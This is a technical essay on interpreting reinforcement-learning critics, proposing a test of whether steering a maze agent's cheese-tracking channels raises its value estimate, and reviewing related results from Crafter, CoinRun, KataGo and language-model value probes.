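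Naderi and colleagues suspected that the critic was using the inventory, the list of tools and materials the agent carries, to measure progress. They took two observations from each of 10,000 episodes, one a fifth of the way through and one four fifths through, and swapped their inventories. In 89.06 percent of episodes, the critic gave a lower estimate with the late inventory than with the early one in both scenes.

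Putting an early inventory into a late scene therefore also raises the estimate. This makes no new reward available, because the agent has already earned most of its achievements by then. Losing its tools would even make the diamond harder to get. The critic's response made sense in training, where a nearly empty inventory coincided with many remaining achievements.

The other edits tested whether the critic takes account of the rules of the game.

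| Edit | Expected result | How often it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove the diamond and the iron pickaxe needed to mine it | Highest estimate with both | 95.61% of 3,483 states |
| Keep or remove the iron and the stone pickaxe needed to mine it | Highest estimate with both | 87.67% of 6,567 states |
| Replace a ripe plant with an unripe one | Lower estimate | 99.31% of 1,883 states |
| Keep or remove visible water, at high and low levels of health and thirst | Water adds most when the agent is thirsty and weak | 82.25% of 9,473 states |
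| Keep or remove visible cows, at high and low levels of health and hunger | Cows add most when the agent is hungry and weak | 83.24% of 9,692 states |

A critic that ranked the four diamond states at random would pass that test 25 percent of the time, so 95.61 percent is a strong result. But a critic that added one bonus for the diamond and another for the pickaxe would also pass, without learning that the agent needs the pickaxe to mine the diamond. The inventory result makes this additive explanation less likely, because extra items usually lower the estimate.

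These tests check only the order of the estimates, but the plant test also reports a size. The ripe plant raised the estimate by 0.652 on average. In each state tested, the agent was about to eat the plant for the first time and earn a reward of 1. An unripe plant may ripen later, so a difference below 1 is reasonable. To find out whether 0.652 is accurate, a researcher would have to run the agent from both versions of each state many times and compare the returns.

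The inventory cue can also override a correct prediction. The agent needs a wooden pickaxe to collect stone, but adding the pickaxe to a state with stone in view typically lowers the estimate. So a critic can respond sensibly to diamonds and still move its estimate in the wrong direction for stone, a more common resource.

All the original states came from normal play, most from just before the agent succeeded at something. Some edited states are also common in play, such as a diamond in view without an iron pickaxe. Others must be rare, such as a scene from early in the game with an inventory from late in the game. The success rates don't separate the common edited states from the rare ones, and they come from a single training run.

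### Objects that raise and lower a CoinRun critic's estimate

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues connected a critic's estimates to particular objects on the screen. They trained a PPO agent on CoinRun, where the only reward is for collecting the coin, so with a discount factor of 0.999 the value estimate is roughly the probability of finishing the level.

"Understanding RL Vision" used integrated gradients to divide a CoinRun agent's value estimate among the activations of a middle layer, then grouped channels that contributed in similar ways. Several groups matched objects in the game. Coins usually raised the estimate, while buzzsaws and enemies usually lowered it.

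To find errors, Hilton and colleagues looked for steps where the outcome of an action differed sharply from the critic's prediction. In one frame, the estimate rose from 95 to 98 percent because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, it fell from 94 to 85 percent because the network mistook the agent itself for a buzzsaw. Both errors lasted a single step and occurred in ordinary play, so the critic can misread images even in familiar levels.

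The false coin is a natural example of the effect the steering test is meant to find, in which the network detects a sign of reward that isn't there and the predicted reward goes up. The estimate rose only 3 points, but it is a probability and started at 95 percent, so it could have risen by at most 5. The same false coin might have had a much larger effect in a level where the agent was likely to fail.

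Hilton and colleagues then edited the network's weights to remove the buzzsaw signal. If v is the direction in activation space that represents buzzsaws, they multiplied the weights of the next layer by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

which removes the part of the activations that lies along v. The share of levels that the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while failures from other causes hardly changed. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised failures from 0.16 to 4.69 percent. They had found both directions by studying the critic, yet removing them changed how the agent played. In this network, then, the same signals affect both outputs.

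However, they judged these edits by how often the agent failed, not by the critic's estimates. The edits also didn't fully blind the agent to buzzsaws. When they made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.20 percent of levels because of them, more than the edited agent did with visible buzzsaws, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them.

Even an accurate critic may respond to a single cue in an unexpected way. In an example from Hilton and colleagues, the value estimate should rise by 2 points when the end of a level comes into view. The end always has both a coin and a long wall. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both solutions are correct in every training level, but a coin alone would add 1 point in the first network and 3 in the second, while a wall alone would add 1 point in the first and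 subtract 1 in the second. The critic that Langosco and colleagues found indifferent to the coin may have relied almost entirely on other signs of the level's end.

### Critics compared with the returns that followed

Neither study measured how far the critic's estimates were from the true return overall. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured this for agents that control simulated robots, trained with PPO and an earlier method called TRPO. The error was quite small on states from the critic's training data, but about 50 percent on held-out states.

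On the same held-out states, the critics' outputs were close to the kind of target they had learned to match in training. But that target is the critic's previous estimate plus a correction, so it can be far from the true return. Suppose the previous estimate is 6, the correction is 0.5 and the true return is 9. A critic that outputs 6.4 misses its target of 6.5 by less than 2 percent and the true return by 29 percent.

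The critic had not trained on the held-out states, but they came from the same tasks as the training states. An activation that never occurs in normal play departs much further from the training data. Walking robots earn rewards throughout an episode, so the 50 percent figure may not apply to a maze with a single reward at the end.

PPO can work well with a critic this inaccurate, so an agent's skill is weak evidence that its value estimates are accurate. The critic still helps, since agents that Ilyas and colleagues trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward. Marchesini and Amato (2023) attribute part of the error to value networks getting stuck in poor solutions in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*. They searched among slightly altered copies of the network for a better one, which improved both the predictions and the agents' returns.

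More recent comparisons use language models trained with PPO to solve problems. A state is the problem plus the part of the answer written so far, and the value is the probability that the finished answer will be correct. Researchers can estimate this probability by having the model complete the answer many times from the same point.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, used this method to separate familiar from unfamiliar states. They kept the language model fixed and trained only the critic. On a scale from 0 to 1, the critic's average error was 0.152 on math problems from its training data and 0.161 on new problems. When every point in an answer was instead assigned the model's average score on that problem, the error was 0.164, so the critic was hardly better than an estimate that ignores the partial answer. Some of this error comes from the reference values, which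 are averages over only 20 completions each. If the true probability is 0.5, such an average is typically off by about 0.09. But the same noise affects all three figures, so it doesn't explain why they are so close.

*Privy to the Foil* (2026) reports that an ordinary PPO critic's error generally grew as the answer got longer. At the last position tested, the PPO critic ordered two states correctly 78 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent for a critic trained with the study's own method. The study used 256 completions per state, which makes its reference more reliable.

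### Flat value maps

The steering test depends most on whether the critic distinguishes between nearby states. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that critics often fail to do this. In the language models tested, the probability of a correct answer sometimes changed sharply from one point to the next while the critic's estimate stayed almost flat or moved the other way. During training, the critic became better at telling successful answers from unsuccessful ones, but its estimates varied less within each answer.

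They also tested PPO in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding holes. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so the true value of a square is the probability of reaching the goal from there. As they enlarged the grid, the critic's value map became smoother and less accurate. They used the same training settings for every size, so part of the effect may come from the agent having less experience with each square in a larger grid.

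One cause is the way PPO trains the critic when the only reward comes at the end. Without discounting, and with λ = 1, every state in an episode has the same target, the final reward R. For an episode with T states, the average squared error then splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σ(vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ(vₜ − v̄)²

Here vₜ is the estimate at step t and v̄ is the average estimate over the episode. The second part penalizes any variation in the estimates during an episode. If R = 1 and the critic outputs 0.4 and then 0.8, the error is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, whereas outputting 0.6 both times gives an error of 0.16. With unlimited experience, the true values would still give the lowest error, because different episodes through the same state end differently. With limited experience, the penalty and the similarity of neighboring states both push the critic toward estimates that vary less from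 state to state. Li and colleagues got better estimates by training the critic on only a few widely spaced states per answer.

As in FrozenLake, the maze agent received reward only at the end of an episode. But it was trained with λ = 0.95 and often reached the cheese, so the flattening might be weaker or stronger than in FrozenLake. If its critic learned a flat map, the value estimate could stay the same near the location the policy was steered toward, even if other parts of the network computed as though reward were there.

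A change in the critic's estimate in the wrong direction would be more misleading than no change, since it would put a dip in a value map where there should be a peak. *TPPO* (2026) shows that when the critic's estimate and the reference value move in opposite directions between two points in an answer, PPO ranks the two advantages in the wrong order. Suppose the real chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.7, but the critic's estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If the answer turns out to be correct, the advantages should be 0.7 and then 0.3, but PPO computes 0.5 and then 0.6.

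A critic that was accurate before steering may be inaccurate afterward. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) describes critic learning as a tracking problem, because every change in the policy alters the states the agent visits and the returns the critic has to predict. Steering changes the policy all at once, with no further training for the critic.

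### Confident and wrong in Go

The largest known critic errors on unfamiliar states come from the board game Go. KataGo, a program that learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human, has a policy head and a value head that estimates its probability of winning. Unlike the maze agent, it uses both heads to search through possible moves, so errors in the value estimate can directly affect its play.

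Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman search setting, but it loses to human amateurs.

In the games KataGo lost, its estimated win probability was typically above 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues measured the error as the negative logarithm of the probability KataGo had given to the actual result. By this measure, a 99 percent prediction has an error of 0.01 if it is right and 4.6 if it is wrong. For most of a lost game, the error was well above its level in games KataGo played against itself. It came close to that level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

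The opponent's value estimates for these games changed more slowly and were less confident. Its network had trained on such games and KataGo's had not, which suggests that KataGo's problem was at least partly unfamiliarity, though its 99 percent estimate did not reflect this.

Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. In layer 25 the activations were fairly similar, but in layer 26 a few channels differed strongly. A later version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions showed changes in the same channels.

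That extra training worked against the original attack but not against new ones. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained the opponent further against a defended version of KataGo, and the opponent's win rate rose from 0 back to 92 percent. After nine rounds of attack and defense, KataGo could beat all the earlier opponents, but a newly trained one won 81 percent of its games against it, again with a ring. These figures measure lost games rather than value estimates, but they suggest that a critic retrained on a few steering edits may not handle others.

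Training pushed the opponent toward positions in which KataGo would lose, whereas researchers choose steering edits for their effect on the policy. The Go results therefore show how large a critic's error can be, but they don't show how often a steering edit would cause one.

### What a rise means when the activations are new

An inaccurate estimate can still show what a network predicts, as KataGo's mistaken 99 percent estimate did. For a steered agent, it is harder to tell whether the critic's output under the edit still works as a prediction of reward.

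The size of the rise in the value estimate doesn't alone show how much reward the critic predicts, because it also depends on the strength of the edit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that real cheese raises an activation in channel 55 to 2, which adds 0.8 to the value estimate. If the effect is proportional, setting the activation to 5.5 adds 2.2. That doesn't mean the network predicts almost three times as much reward, because the reward in training was always 10 and the critic never had to learn how to interpret an activation of 5.5.

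Activations that are each within the normal range can still form a combination unfamiliar to the critic. In training, the eleven cheese-tracking channels all followed the same piece of cheese, much as the coin and the wall appeared together in CoinRun. The critic might add 3 points for channel 55 and subtract 2 for the other ten together, giving the correct total of 1. Editing channel 55 alone would then raise the estimate three times too much, and editing only the other ten would lower it. Copying all eleven channels from another maze keeps them consistent with one another, so the size of the change in the estimate is easier to interpret.

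A small rise in the critic's estimate may be no larger than the changes caused by irrelevant details. If changing the maze's background moves the estimate by 0.3, a rise of 0.1 at the location the policy was steered toward is weak evidence of expected reward.

The most informative comparison is between the rise the edit causes in the critic's estimates and the rise real cheese causes when it is on the same square. If real cheese raises the nearby estimates by 0.8 and the edit raises them by 0.7 in the same pattern, the simplest explanation is that the critic is responding to the edit as it responds to cheese. If the edit raises them by 4, and estimates in normal play never differ by more than 1, the critic is extrapolating, and the extra 3.2 is not evidence of how much reward the agent expects.

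## How should the test be run and its result read?

The test compares how much a steering edit raises the value estimate near the steered location with how much real cheese raises it in the same place. If the edit causes a large share of the rise that cheese does, the critic predicts reward there. If cheese raises the estimate and the edit doesn't, the edit has redirected the mouse without changing the predicted reward. If cheese has almost no effect either, the test is inconclusive, which could easily happen with the maze agent. This procedure is a proposal that nobody seems to have run and published, though many of its parts come from experiments on other questions.

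### Three value maps

The researcher makes three value maps of each maze, with one run of the network for every free square:

1. Take the cheese out of the maze and run the unedited network. This gives the baseline map, V₀.
2. Leave the maze empty and run the network with the steering edit. This gives V_edit.
3. Remove the edit, draw real cheese at the steered location and run the network again. This gives V_cheese.

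Each run should save the action probabilities as well as the value estimate. Mini and colleagues also removed the cheese when they measured steering, to make the results less variable. But every maze the network trained on had cheese, so the researcher should measure V₀ and V_edit again with cheese elsewhere in the maze.

It is best to choose the mazes and targets before looking at any value estimates. Mini and colleagues picked the strength of +5.5 by hand on one maze, so that maze should be left out. Targets on the mouse's usual route to the top-right corner should also be left out, since the critic may predict a high reward there because of the corner. Naderi and colleagues had a similar problem in Crafter, where a diamond can be valuable to an agent without an iron pickaxe if it has the materials to make one, so they excluded states in which the agent had those materials.

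The top left of the maze is a reasonable target. It is far from where the cheese was during training, and a member of the maze team guessed that steering works there about half the time, compared with 14 percent for the bottom right.

### Has the mouse changed course?

The saved action probabilities are enough to calculate how often the mouse would reach the steered location. A reader of the blog post by Mini and colleagues suggested treating the policy as a Markov chain, a process in which the next position depends only on the current one. The maze agent fits this description because it has no memory. Its action probabilities give a table of the chances of moving from each square to each neighboring square. Multiplying the table by itself gives the chances after two moves, and each further squaring doubles the number of moves. If the calculation keeps the mouse at the target once it arrives,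 the result is the probability of arriving within, say, 128 moves.

If this probability is 0.10 without the edit and 0.60 with it, the policy has clearly changed and the value maps are worth comparing. The researcher should also compare the average number of moves with the length of the shortest path, because an edit that makes the mouse wander at random will sometimes bring it to the target too.

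Mazes where steering fails are still useful. If the value estimate rises as much in them as in mazes where steering works, the edit affects the critic whether or not it changes where the mouse goes. That wouldn't be surprising, since the mouse sometimes ignores real cheese too.

### Near squares and far squares

The edit changes the value estimate at a square s by V_edit(s) − V₀(s), and real cheese changes it by V_cheese(s) − V₀(s). The researcher averages each change over the squares near the steered location, for example those two to five moves away. The average excludes the target square because the critic never trained on an image with the mouse on the cheese. A single activation also can't mark an exact square, since each one corresponds to about 1.6 maze squares in each direction.

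Each square near the target needs a comparison square far from it. The two should have similar baseline estimates, because an estimate that is already high has less room to rise. They should also be about equally far from the top-right corner and be the same kind of square, such as a junction or a dead end.

The far change under the edit should be compared with the far change under real cheese, not simply subtracted from the near change. With the maze agent's discount factor, cheese that the mouse is sure to reach is worth almost as much from 20 moves away as from two, so an accurate critic might raise its estimate nearly everywhere.

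Suppose cheese raises the value estimates by 4.0 on near squares and 1.0 on far ones. An edit that raises them by 3.0 and 0.75 produces the same pattern at three quarters of the size. An edit that raises both by 3.0 lifts the whole map, which might happen if the network's estimates reflected a generally higher chance of the mouse succeeding. If cheese itself raises both by 4.0, the researcher can't use the far squares to distinguish a cheese-like effect from a general rise and has to rely on the control edits.

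### Control edits

The best template for the control edits comes from research on language models. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied models that had to find their way through a small grid with hidden obstacles or buy products in a simulated web shop. They trained linear readouts to predict from a model's activations which available action was best, then edited the activations to push the model toward the action that the readout favored.

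Their main edit added the change in activations that normally goes with a change in value. In the grid, they estimated this change from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one square was blocked. The edit shifted the models' preferences fairly consistently in the later layers. To check that the size of the edit wasn't responsible, they tried other edits of the same size, which used either a random direction, a shuffled version of the main edit, or the readout's own direction. The random and shuffled edits didn't reproduce the pattern consistently. The readout's own direction had an effect at some layers, but not in the same way across tasks.

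A **random edit of equal size** shows how much the value estimate moves when the edit has nothing to do with cheese. "Equal size" usually means that the squared changes in all the activations have the same sum. Suppose the edit to channel 55 raises one activation from −0.5 to 5.5, a change of 6. A random edit of the same size, spread over all 32,768 activations in the layer, changes each of them by only about 0.03. Changes that small may have no effect at all, which would make this control too weak. The researcher should also change a single activation by 6 at the same position in randomly chosen channels.

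Random edits can also be strong enough to make the policy incoherent, as the maze team found. So it makes sense to match the edits by their effect on the policy too. Poupart and colleagues have a formula for this. To change the action probabilities by a chosen amount ε, they multiply a steering vector v by

α = √( 2ε / vᵀFv )

ε is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and the matrix F describes how quickly the action probabilities change with the activations. In their gridworld, they aimed for a KL divergence of 0.1 and measured 0.097. The formula relies on an approximation for small changes, so for an edit as large as +5.5 the researcher would have to adjust the strength by trial and error.

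Running 100 random edits instead of one lets the researcher see whether the rise from the cheese edit lies outside the range that random edits produce.

One control is to edit a channel that doesn't track cheese. Setting an activation in channel 52 to +5.5 would show whether any large activation at that position raises the value estimate. Mini and colleagues picked this channel at random for a similar comparison. Replacing its activations with those from another maze changed the action probabilities by 0.06 percent on average, wherever the cheese was in the other maze. The same replacement in channel 55 changed them by 0.18 percent when the cheese was in the same place and 0.31 percent when it was in a different place.

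But channel 52 has little influence on the policy and may have little on the critic too, in which case a flat value map would show only that the channel is weak. A stricter comparison would use an edit that steers the mouse without a cheese signal, such as one built from the gradients of the policy's action probabilities. If that edit raised the value estimate near the target as much as the edit to channel 55 did, the rise would not be specific to cheese.

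In a **shuffled edit**, the researcher copies the eleven cheese-tracking channels from a maze with cheese at the target, then shuffles the positions within each channel. The activations keep their usual sizes but no longer mark one place. If the value map rises as much as before, the critic is responding to the amount of activation in these channels, not its location. Nobody seems to have tried this on the maze agent, but it uses the same idea as the shuffled edits by Luo and colleagues.

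The edit can be tested at several strengths. The researcher first records how high channel 55's activation goes at real cheese in unedited mazes, then tests a quarter, a half and all of that level, with +5.5 as a final comparison if it lies above the normal range. A rise in the value estimate that appears only above the normal range is probably extrapolation. Editing more channels may allow smaller changes to each one, since Mini and colleagues used +2.3 when they edited seven channels and +1.0 when they edited all eleven.

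Luo and colleagues tried strengths of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and summarized the response as the slope of a straight line. That slope depends mostly on the strongest edit. A response that grows steadily to 8 at the highest strength has a slope of 0.50, while one that stays at zero until it jumps to 8 at the highest strength has a slope of 0.48. These two results would mean very different things for the critic, so the researcher should report the value change at each strength.

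Placing real cheese elsewhere in the maze lets the researcher check whether the edit lowers the value estimate near that cheese, which helps distinguish moving the reward from adding a second one. The researcher can also place cheese at the steered location. Suppose the average estimate near that location is 1.0 with neither cheese nor edit, 4.0 with the edit alone, 5.0 with cheese alone, and 5.1 with both. The edit adds 3.0 when the location is empty but only 0.1 when cheese is already there. This suggests that the edit and the cheese affect the critic through the same signal, provided that the estimate isn't already at its maximum. An edit that only made the location more salient should raise the estimate more when cheese is there than when the location is empty.

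### The ratio

The main result is the near change from the edit divided by the near change from real cheese:

R = average of [V_edit(s) − V₀(s)] / average of [V_cheese(s) − V₀(s)]

Both averages cover the same near squares. The division also removes the unknown scale of the value head.

The researcher should average within each maze first and then across mazes, so that mazes with more near squares don't count for more. Luo and colleagues did something similar with web pages that offered more pairs of products to compare. The researcher should divide only after averaging, because if ratios were computed for each maze, a single maze in which cheese changed the estimate by 0.01 could produce a very large ratio and distort the average.

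The table gives three invented results as examples. The fourth column shows how far the ratio could move if each change were off by up to 0.1.

| Near change from the edit | Near change from real cheese | Ratio | Range with errors of 0.1 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.75 | 0.71 to 0.79 | The critic predicts reward at the steered location |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.025 | 0 to 0.05 | The edit redirects the mouse without a rise in value |
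| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 to no upper limit | No verdict |

An edit to channel 55 leaves the other ten cheese-tracking channels unchanged, and real cheese probably affects the network in other ways too, so we would expect this partial imitation to raise the value estimate somewhat less than real cheese does. A ratio of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that the agent expects three quarters of a piece of cheese. The reading also depends on the controls. If random edits with the same effect on the policy add 2.5 to the value estimate at the near squares, a rise of 3.0 is no longer impressive.

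A ratio of 0.025 is informative because we know the critic can respond to cheese at that location. The edit redirected the mouse but reproduced almost none of what makes the critic predict reward there.

If the edit and real cheese each change the value estimate by 0.1, the ratio of 1.0 is not evidence that their effects match, because both changes are within the error. Nor does the edit's small change show that the mouse was redirected without expecting reward. This critic hardly responds to cheese at that location, so its estimate would probably have stayed flat whatever the edit did to the rest of the network.

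### A critic that may follow the corner

The test has a serious chance of being inconclusive for the maze agent. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 region, so a critic could predict reward fairly well from the mouse's distance to that region, without using the cheese's exact position. The CoinRun critic similarly seems to have made little use of the coin.

The maze network shows some evidence of a similar problem. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer can be read as directions to go up, down, left or right. Following these directions leads to the cheese when it is in the top-right region, but often leads to the top right even when the cheese is elsewhere. The value head depends on the same layer, so it may get little usable information about cheese outside the training region. But the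 mouse often finds such cheese, so the layer must carry some information about it.

Other critics have given value estimates that vary too little to interpret. *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents* describes PPO agents trained to play Pong, whose critic gave mostly flat estimates until the ball had already passed the agent. A steering test on that critic would have had little to measure for most of each rally.

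The researcher should therefore test the critic's response to real cheese before steering anything, which requires only V₀ and V_cheese. A simple score, modeled on the Crafter tests, is the share of mazes in which adding cheese raises the near estimates. If cheese had no effect on the critic's estimates, the score would be about 50 percent. The size of the rise matters too, because even a reliable increase of 0.1 would be hard to compare with the effect of an edit.

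If the critic fails this check at the top left, moving the target to the top right isn't a good solution, because the mouse tends to go there anyway. Integrated gradients, which *Understanding RL Vision* used in CoinRun, could show whether the maze critic responds to the corner instead.

A better option would be the maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained with cheese anywhere in a 15×15 region. Its training put much more pressure on the critic to learn where the cheese was, although the researcher would first have to find that agent's cheese-tracking channels. At the other extreme, Mini and colleagues found that the agents trained with cheese in a 1×1 or 2×2 region didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region. Running the cheese check on all fifteen maze agents would show how the critic's response depends on the training region.

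### Steering without the rise in value

If the ratio is high, a stronger test is to cancel the rise in value and see whether the mouse still goes to the steered location. This is easiest at the end of the shared trunk, where the researcher can remove the part of a change that affects the value head's output, as in the earlier example with two numbers. For each square, the researcher records the numbers that both heads receive with and without the edit, takes the difference and removes that part of it. The value head then gives exactly its unedited output on every square, while the policy head computes new action probabilities. Nonlinearity in the earlier layers doesn't affect this result, because the researcher measures the difference after those layers.

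Suppose the mouse reaches the target with probability 0.10 without the edit, 0.60 with the full edit, and 0.58 after the researcher removes the part of the edit that raised the value estimate. Then the mouse's turn toward the target didn't depend on that part. If the probability fell to 0.15 instead, most of what turned the mouse would lie along the direction that the value head reads. That wouldn't mean the higher estimate caused the turn, since the policy head never receives the estimate. The removal could also have lowered the probability through general damage, so the researcher should compare it with removing an equally large part in random directions.

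A more demanding version makes the correction at the layer of the original edit, where seven more convolutions follow. If a is the list of activations there, d is the current edit and g is the gradient of the value estimate with that edit in place, each round of correction is

d_new = d − ( (V(a + d) − V(a)) / (g·g) ) g

The gradient changes as the activations do, so the researcher has to repeat this step until the two value estimates agree, separately for every position of the mouse. This is no longer a simple edit to one activation, but it tests whether the later layers can still compute a route when the changed activations no longer raise the value estimate.

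If the mouse still goes to the target, the policy's output and the critic's output are independent in this respect, because one can change without the other. This result doesn't show that the mouse has no goal there. The researcher can cancel the rise in value that real cheese causes in the same way, and the mouse may well go to the cheese as before, in which case we would still say it was pursuing cheese.

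The correction removes only the weighted sum that the value head uses. When applied at the end of the trunk, it leaves the raised activation in channel 55 and most of what the network computed from it. If a goal is whatever draws the mouse to a particular place, as Turner suggested, that goal could lie entirely in what remains. The network could also still contain a prediction of reward in a form that its value head doesn't use.

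The opposite edit, which raises only the value estimate, wouldn't settle the question either. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, changing the readout by a calibrated amount along its own direction had little effect on the models' choices. A fixed edit at the end of the maze agent's trunk also can't guide the mouse to a particular place.

### Outcomes and explanations

The table applies when the edit has changed the mouse's course and reaches the critic. A change counts as large if it is well outside the range that random edits produce.

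| Near change from real cheese | Near change from the edit | Further result | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Same pattern as real cheese, and the control edits have little effect | A false belief about the cheese, or a goal signal that both heads use |
| Large | Large | Control edits with the same effect on the policy raise the estimate as much | A general disturbance of the critic; the rise is not evidence of expected reward |
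| Large | Large | The edit raises the whole map, while cheese raises mainly the near squares | A higher predicted chance of success everywhere, or a general disturbance |
| Large | Large | The rise appears only above the normal range of activations | Extrapolation by the critic; repeat with weaker edits or more channels |
| Large | Small | The estimate stays flat when the target is empty, but the edit adds to it when cheese is there | Heightened salience, possibly with redirected movement |
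| Large | Small | The estimate stays flat in both cases | Redirected movement, a goal that the critic doesn't use, or salience that has no further effect on visible cheese |
| Large | Clear fall | The fall is largest near the target | A critic that takes account of the missed cheese (if there is cheese elsewhere), or extrapolation |
| Small | Large | Cheese has little effect at any target outside the top right | Extrapolation, or a signal in the channel that the critic links to reward for some other reason, such as the corner |
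| Small | Small | None needed | All of the explanations; the test gives no verdict |
| Large | Large, then canceled | The mouse still goes to the target | Separate readouts for policy and value; a goal and a false belief both remain possible |
| Large | Large, then canceled | The mouse no longer goes there, though removing random parts has little effect | Overlap between the directions that the two heads read; a goal and a false belief both remain possible |

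## Can the reading be taken from an agent without a critic?

If an agent has no critic, a researcher can get a partial substitute for the reading by training a probe to predict reward from the agent's activations. Bush and colleagues used a similar method to predict a Sokoban agent's moves. Some reward probes are about as accurate as a real critic. But a probe's output is weaker evidence of what the agent expects, because the agent may not use the information the probe reads. A steering edit can also change the probe's output without affecting anything else in the network.

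### Agents with no value output to read

An agent may keep its critic in a separate network, which editing the policy network doesn't change. It may also have been trained without a critic, as many language models are. A PPO critic for a language model is a model of similar size, and Choi, Ahn and colleagues estimate in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) that it roughly doubles the resources needed for training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead has the model answer the same prompt several times and uses the average reward of those answers in place of the critic's prediction. If three of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.375, so a correct answer is 0.625 better than expected and a wrong one is 0.375 worse. Because GRPO trains no critic, the finished model has no output that predicts reward.

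The simplest probe is linear, like the maze agent's value head. But training the value head also changed the layers below it, while fitting a probe to recorded activations doesn't change the network.

The researcher has to choose what the probe should predict. A probe trained to predict the returns that followed learns what tends to happen to the agent, which may differ from the agent's own estimate. If the probe is trained to predict a critic's outputs instead, it also learns the critic's mistakes.

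### A probe for Pong

In 2024, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for value information inside the PPO agents from the previous section that played Pong against each other. They mainly studied an agent with separate convolutional networks for the policy and the critic, and did not inspect their agents in which the two shared layers.

They first tried to find the value without labels. In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a position worth 0.8 to one player is worth −0.8 to the other. They recorded both players' views of each moment, s and s′, and trained a probe f to minimize

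L = (f(s) + f(s′))² + α[ (1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s′)|)² ]

The first term is zero when the two outputs are opposite. A probe that always output 0 would also make it zero, so the second term pushes the outputs toward 1 and −1.

With some versions of the second term, this worked in the late layers of the critic. In the early layers and in the policy network, the probe often instead picked up which side the ball was on or approaching.

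The loss helps explain this failure. The side the ball is on also reverses when the players swap views, so a probe that outputs 1 for one side and −1 for the other has a loss of zero. In an even rally, the correct values might be 0.1 and −0.1, which satisfy the first term but give a loss of 1.62α from the second. A probe that tracks the ball's side can therefore have a lower loss than one that estimates value accurately, so the failure is not evidence that the policy network lacked value information.

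Dumas and colleagues also trained probes that recovered the value head's output from the policy network. But that output hardly changed until the ball had passed the agent, so a probe could match most of it by detecting whether the ball had passed, which is again information about the ball's position. Dumas and colleagues gave no quantitative score for any probe, so it is unclear how accurate the recovered values were.

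A reader suggested a better check, which is to edit the game so that the paddle misses the ball by increasing distances and see whether the probe's output changes as expected reward should. The team agreed that this would be a good addition. The team's label-free method wouldn't work for the maze agent because the mouse has no opponent.

### Reward predictions from a language model's activations

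Choi and colleagues provide much better measurements. Their method, POISE, trains a language model by reinforcement learning with a linear probe in place of a critic. The model writes two answers to each prompt. The probe predicts the average reward for that prompt from activations at the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning, plus the model's average uncertainty about its next word.

Each answer's reward is compared with a prediction made from the other answer's activations, because a baseline that depended on the answer being graded would bias the training. The full method averaged 50.1 percent on seven sets of math problems, but the average fell to 40.7 in a version with one answer per prompt and no such separation. PPO with a full-sized critic averaged 49.3.

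On one 4-billion-parameter model, the probe's predictions correlated with the average reward over eight answers at up to 0.82. Across several models and kinds of task, the probe was often more accurate than a separate critic. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, which could use activations from a generated answer when that critic could not.

This probe gives a single number for the whole prompt, so it can't show whether predicted reward rises as the model gets closer to a particular outcome, which is a large limitation for the steering test.

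In *How Much, Then Where* (August 2026), Ma, Sun and colleagues trained language models to do household tasks, shop online and do science experiments in text-based environments. They attached a small value head to the model's last layer and read its estimate just before each action. To get training targets for the head, they returned to one or two points in an episode, let the current policy continue four times from each, and recorded the results. The head's predictions correlated with sampled returns at 0.91, 0.87 and 0.83 in the three environments.

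Ma and colleagues block this value head's training signal from reaching the layers it shares with the policy, so the head reads those layers without changing them. This makes it much like a probe trained alongside the policy. The information it reads must come from the model's earlier training or from learning to act. In the maze agent, by contrast, training the value head may have put reward information that the policy never needed into the trunk.

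A probe can also do well by using a simple feature that correlates with reward. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether it would solve a problem. Averaged over four models and two sets of problems, the probes ranked a solved problem above an unsolved one 67 percent of the time. Ranking by question length alone did so 62 percent of the time.

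### Decodable information and used information

Even an accurate probe shows only that someone can compute the value from the activations. Suppose a layer of the maze network contains the positions of the mouse and the cheese. A probe with its own hidden layer could calculate the distance between them and convert it into a return of 9.8, even if the policy used the positions only to find a direction. In that case the probe would be predicting the reward, rather than the agent.

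Adding a probe's direction to the activations can help test whether the network uses that direction, but the results are often disappointing. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that could read whether a model's answer would be correct, but in small tests, none of seven ways of choosing a steering direction consistently changed how often the model succeeded on new questions. *Representation Without Control* (2026) makes the general point that a variable can be readable in the activations without driving a model's choices, so combining a readout with steering is a stronger test than using either alone.

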